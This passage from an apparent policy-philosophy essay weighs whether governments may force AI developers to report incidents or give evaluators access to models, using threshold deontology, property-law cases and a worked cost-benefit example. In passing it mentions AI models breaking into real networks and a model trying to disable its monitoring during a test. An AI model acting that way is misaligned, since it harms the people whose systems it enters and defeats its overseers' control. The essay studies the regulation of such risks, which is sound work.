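Even the non-interference thesis may have an exception for disasters. In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asked whether people may violate rights to avert "catastrophic moral horror", and wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question. Anyone who wants to compel AI developers has a reason to argue for this exception. If a model could help someone make a pandemic virus, a company's wish to keep inspectors out looks trivial, but so does almost any use of force when the disaster is big enough.

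### Threshold deontology

Deontologists think that some acts, such as torturing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would have the best results. Absolutists hold that no disaster could justify such acts, while threshold deontologists hold that they are wrong until enough is at stake, after which the consequences determine whether they are wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* entry, a person may not torture someone to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand.

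The threshold may differ from one wrong to another. *Deontologists Can Be Moderate* (Cook, 2017) cites Thomas Nagel's suggestion that killing an innocent person might be permissible if nothing else would prevent fifty deaths, and Samantha Brennan's view that much less would justify punching someone on the nose. On this view, forcing a company to give access to its model needs far less justification than torture does, since nobody gets hurt and the company keeps the model.

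Stakes above a threshold can also remove a permission. People may normally spend their time and money on their own projects even when they could do more good elsewhere, but some philosophers think they lose this freedom when refusing to help would be disastrous. A developer that turns evaluators away relies on this kind of permission. Losing it would make the refusal wrong, but wouldn't by itself show that anyone may force the developer to let evaluators in.

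Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, argued against the whole approach. One objection is that any particular threshold is arbitrary, because nothing seems to explain why torture should become permissible at 1,000 lives rather than at 900 or 2,000. Another concerns cases just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives, and 999 people will die unless someone kills an innocent man. Killing him would be wrong, but if a bystander first pushes one more person into danger, killing him becomes permissible and all 1,000 survive. The theory seems flawed because it rewards people for creating danger.

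A defender can answer that someone who creates an emergency on purpose may not use it as an excuse, just as a person who starts a fight in order to kill his opponent usually can't plead self-defence. Regulators face a milder temptation to overstate the danger. An agency that may inspect a model once the expected damage reaches $1 billion has a reason to estimate it at $1.01 billion, so someone outside the agency should check the figure.

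The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer. One reply is that the threshold is a range within which a person may either act or refrain, but then each end of the range needs explaining. Another is that the line is vague, like the line between a few grains of sand and a heap. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, which addresses a parallel problem about which beings count morally, rejects the appeal to vagueness and argues that crossing a threshold makes a moderate difference, not a radical one. A legislature could use the same idea. As danger grew, it could require developers first to report, then to run tests under observation, and only later to give access to a model's weights. Setting one of these thresholds slightly too high or too low would then do little harm.

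The threshold argument is weaker for AI than it first appears. Nagel, whom Cook quotes, would override a constraint only for reasons that are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". Warnings about AI disasters are weighty, but nobody can be extremely certain that they are right.

The other is that governments want permanent powers, whereas the standard examples, such as the ticking bomb, are one-off emergencies. A similar dispute arose over the death penalty after Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that the state may be obliged to execute murderers if doing so prevents enough murders. The law professor Carol Steiker replied in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* that accepting a threshold does not commit anyone to capital punishment, even if it is proven to deter. Inspecting a model is far milder than an execution, but the ticking-bomb example can't justify a permanent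 inspection scheme, because the scheme would also operate in years when no disaster was near.

### Enforcing a duty or infringing a right

People who argue from high stakes often confuse two claims. The first is that a great enough danger gives the developer an enforceable duty to help, so it has no right to refuse. The second is that the developer keeps its right to refuse, but the state may infringe that right and must then make up for doing so. Valentini allows for the second when she says that forcing someone to be beneficent is always wrong in one respect, though other considerations can outweigh the wrong.

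The best-known example of a justified infringement comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978). A hiker caught in a blizzard finds a locked, empty cabin. He breaks a window, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought the hiker was justified but owed the owner compensation. If the owner had lost his property rights during the storm, it would be hard to explain why the hiker should pay.

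The Minnesota Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). A steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore out, and the ship battered the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court held that the crew had acted prudently, but that the shipowner had to pay because it had deliberately saved its ship at the dock owner's expense. Two judges dissented, arguing that anyone who builds a dock and rents it to ships accepts the risk of storm damage.

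However, the dock owner could not lawfully have cast the ship off. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), the Vermont Supreme Court had allowed a family to sue a dock owner whose employee untied their boat in a storm. The owner in such cases can't keep people out and has only a right to payment. Some philosophers conclude that the right to exclude others never covered storms, so nobody who docks during one infringes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach "specificationist" because it writes the exceptions into each moral rule, and notes that many people find it ad hoc.

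Suppose a government makes a developer give it access to a model for 30 days, which costs the company $20 million. If the danger gives the developer an enforceable duty to provide access, the developer bears that cost, and the state may punish it for refusing. If the state is instead infringing the developer's right, it should pay the $20 million, and more if its evaluators let the weights leak. The state could still override a refusal, much as the hiker broke the window, but it would have less reason to treat the company as a wrongdoer.

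Which claim fits depends partly on who created the danger. The dock owner in *Vincent* had done nothing to cause the storm. A developer that has trained a dangerous model did cause the problem, so it has a weak claim to payment. If the evaluation finds the model harmless, the developer was in the dock owner's position. A fair rule would therefore make the state pay for evaluations that find no serious danger, and have someone independent of both sides decide what the evaluation found. The prospect of paying would also discourage officials from ordering evaluations on a hunch.

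American law is less generous to property owners when officials act for the public. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), San Francisco's chief magistrate ordered a building blown up to stop a fire from spreading. The California Supreme Court held that the magistrate did not have to pay the owner, even for goods the owner said he could have saved. But the fire would probably have destroyed the building anyway, while a developer's trade secrets may be at no risk until the state demands to see them.

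### A numerical example

Half of the $20 million is the cost of staff time, computing and delay. The other $10 million is the expected loss from theft, because the evaluation adds a 0.1% chance that someone steals the weights, which are worth $10 billion.

The government fears the model will cause a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage. If only expected losses matter, the order is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of the attack by more than 1 in 5,000, because a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing $100 billion has an expected cost of $20 million.

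If the government fears human extinction, eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, so the same order is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 4 billion. Confiscating every frontier developer's computers, at a cost of $1 trillion, would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability by 1 in 80,000. If the government also counts 10 quadrillion people who might live in the future, a reduction of 1 in 100 billion is enough to make confiscation worthwhile.

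Nobody can measure a probability that small or disprove an official's claim about it, so an official who wanted the computers for some other reason could always use this argument. Someone could equally claim a 1 in 100 billion chance that confiscation would cause extinction, for instance by delaying a defence against a future pandemic. The calculation then supports either policy, depending on which unsupported number one uses.

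Four limits would make the argument more useful:

- **Evidence:** The government may count only reductions in risk that independent experts can support with test results or past incidents, and it must use the low end of their estimates.
- **Necessity:** It may count only what the order adds to the best less intrusive option.
- **Proportion:** The benefit must be at least five times the cost, because the state is overriding a refusal.
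- **Duration:** The order expires after 30 days, and any renewal has to pass the same test.

Models like the one in the cyberattack example have already broken into real networks. Suppose experts estimate a 0.5% to 2% chance that this one will cause a $100 billion attack within a year, and expect that access would let them find enough flaws to halve that chance. At the low end, the order would cut the probability from 0.5% to 0.25%, reducing the expected loss by $250 million.

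The developer might, however, be able to run the tests itself while officials watched. This would cost $2 million and cut the probability to 0.35%, a reduction worth $150 million. Full access would therefore add $100 million of benefit for $18 million of extra cost, a ratio of about 5.6, so the order narrowly passes. If the experts expect a second month to achieve a tenth as much as the first, it would be worth $25 million, only 1.25 times its cost of $20 million, so they would have to stop after 30 days.

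Confiscation is far from justified. It would cost $1 trillion, while removing the whole 0.5% risk of a cyberattack would be worth only $500 million, and no evidence supports the 1 in 100 billion figure.

These limits do not rule out drastic measures in all circumstances. If good evidence showed that confiscation would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, the benefit would be $800 trillion, or 800 times the cost. Some people think the evidence is already that strong, and a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues shows that serious worry is common among experts. The median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5%. But this is an opinion about the total risk, and the test requires an estimate of how much a particular order would reduce it.

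Requiring five times the cost is as arbitrary as any other threshold, and a developer could object to it on that ground. But a legislature has to choose some number, and it can debate that number in public. Without a set number, each official would apply a private standard that nobody could check.

The evidence requirement creates a more serious problem, since the experts may need access to get the evidence. The law could require less evidence for measures that mainly gather information than for those that stop a company from running or selling its model. Officials could then demand a report, or a short trial evaluation, on reasonable suspicion. If the trial produced no evidence, they would have no basis for going further.

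### Wellman's argument from rescue

Most libertarians who accept a minimal state let it ban private revenge, and many let it tax people to pay for the police. The philosopher Christopher Wellman argues that this coercion is itself justified by a duty to rescue people from danger. His argument, as Klosko (2004), in *Duties to Assist Others and Political Obligations*, reports it, has roughly this form:

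- Without a state, people would face the violence and lawlessness that Thomas Hobbes described.
- Only a state that uses coercion can rescue them from it.
- People have a duty to help others who are in serious danger.
- The state may therefore coerce each citizen for the sake of everybody else, because other people's peril "can limit our own moral rights".

If Wellman is right, even a minimal state enforces a positive duty. A libertarian who accepts such a state could not reject compulsory reporting just because it requires a company to act. They would have to show that reporting is too burdensome or isn't needed.

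Wellman appeals to the danger facing others because he thinks coercing someone for her own benefit would be paternalistic. Klosko replies that Wellman has to assume that people clearly need security and that only the state can provide it. If both assumptions are true, the citizen whom the state coerces also needs security and can't get it elsewhere. She then falls under the principle of fairness, which holds that people who benefit from a joint effort should do their share. Klosko concludes that the assumptions Wellman needs for a duty of rescue also support the duty of fairness he rejects.

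Klosko also thinks that a duty of rescue is too weak to support everything a state does. Nobody has to run into a collapsing building to save a stranger, yet states impose heavy taxes and sometimes send people to war. Duties of fairness ordinarily have no such limit on sacrifice, but they don't cover help for people who give nothing in return. Klosko would therefore combine the two principles.

Both principles could apply to developers. A duty of rescue supports requiring a report that takes little effort, and perhaps an evaluation if the burden is small for a company of that size. Fairness may support requiring more, because a developer relies on the police to deter people from stealing its weights and benefits when its rivals keep their models under control.

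A developer might still object that it would prefer to do its own safety testing. The philosopher A. John Simmons raises a similar objection to the principle of fairness, saying that people should be free to provide some public goods for themselves. Klosko answers that private provision can't supply the most important ones, such as defence against foreign armies. Whether this is true of AI testing is a factual question. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion, which is evidence that developers' own checks aren't enough, but not that government evaluators would have done better.

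Klosko's account also offers some protection against arguments from tiny probabilities. He accepts that a greater good can justify an effort that is less likely to succeed, but he denies that anyone must contribute when success is highly unlikely, however great the good. But he simply assumes that others may compel a person to contribute if it would be wrong for her not to. Defenders of the non-interference thesis reject that assumption, so they can accept much of what he says about duties without accepting that the state may enforce them.

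### What compulsion could make worse

Governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency has passed. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and it was still in force 45 years later. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Within weeks the authorities used it to put 24 climate activists under house arrest during a UN conference. The state of emergency lasted almost two years, and just before it ended parliament wrote versions of several of its powers into ordinary law. The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, also remained in force long after the war ended.

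An expiry date offers limited protection because the legislature can extend it. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records in terrorism and spying cases, was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress repeatedly extended it until it lapsed in March 2020. A 30-day limit on access to a model would need stricter renewal rules. The agency should have to bring new evidence to a judge each time it wants to renew an order, and the power to issue orders should end unless the legislature votes to keep it.

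Compulsion could also drive developers to countries that don't impose it. In the numerical example, full access cuts the risk to 0.25%, and the observed tests cut it to 0.35%. Suppose a developer that moves abroad escapes all oversight and its risk rises to 1%. The observed tests are then safer if they wouldn't make the developer leave and full access has more than about a 13% chance of doing so.

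The chance that developers will move abroad to avoid the law depends partly on what it regulates, since they can escape a rule about training more easily than one about sales. Moving is also expensive when the work depends on huge data centres and a small number of specialists. The objection that developers will leave is most serious for a small country acting alone, and for internal models that a company does not plan to sell anywhere.

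Regulators make mistakes too. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing, and two crashes then killed 346 people. An AI regulator could likewise approve a dangerous model, and customers who trusted its judgement might take fewer precautions. Governments also lose secrets. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers had stolen records of background checks on 21.5 million people. If government evaluators raised the chance of losing the weights in the example by 1 percentage point instead of 0.1, the expected loss from theft would grow from $10 million to $100 million, and the order would cost more than it was worth.

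These are good reasons to limit compulsory access, but much weaker reasons to limit compulsory reporting. A developer is unlikely to move abroad to avoid sending a short factual report. A leaked report could expose an unrepaired flaw, but it would not let a thief run the model.

### Do cheap duties need high stakes?

Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's network. Warning the hospital costs $50,000 in staff time, and the hospital will lose $2 million if the stolen passwords stay in use. The warning is worth sending if it has more than a 2.5% chance of preventing that loss. This calculation doesn't assume a catastrophe, and the developer's duty to deal with a danger it created is enough to justify compelling it to send the warning.

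The duty isn't too demanding even if the developer loses far more than $50,000 because customers leave and the hospital sues. A company has no right to keep customers who would leave if they knew the truth, or to avoid paying for damage it is liable for, though those losses matter when a legislature sets the fine. The developer could more fairly complain about the legal costs of opportunistic lawsuits, and limiting how others can use the report would partly address that complaint.

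Relying on high stakes can weaken a reporting law. SB 53's test of increased catastrophic risk gave California officials a reason to decide that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face. A legislature that justifies reporting only by the risk of catastrophe may require reports only about catastrophes, and smaller incidents that could give early warning would go unreported.

The argument from high stakes matters more when an incident has no victim, such as a model's failed attempt to disable its monitoring during an internal test, because the duty to report is then justified by preventing later harm. The stakes must be more than trivial but needn't be enormous, because reporting takes little effort and the developer itself is running the risky test.

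The case for compulsory access to an unreleased model that has not yet harmed anyone depends much more on high stakes, because such access is burdensome and the state can't present it as a condition of sale. To justify an order, the state needs evidence that the model could do very serious damage and a good reason to think that outside evaluators would find something the developer's staff had missed.
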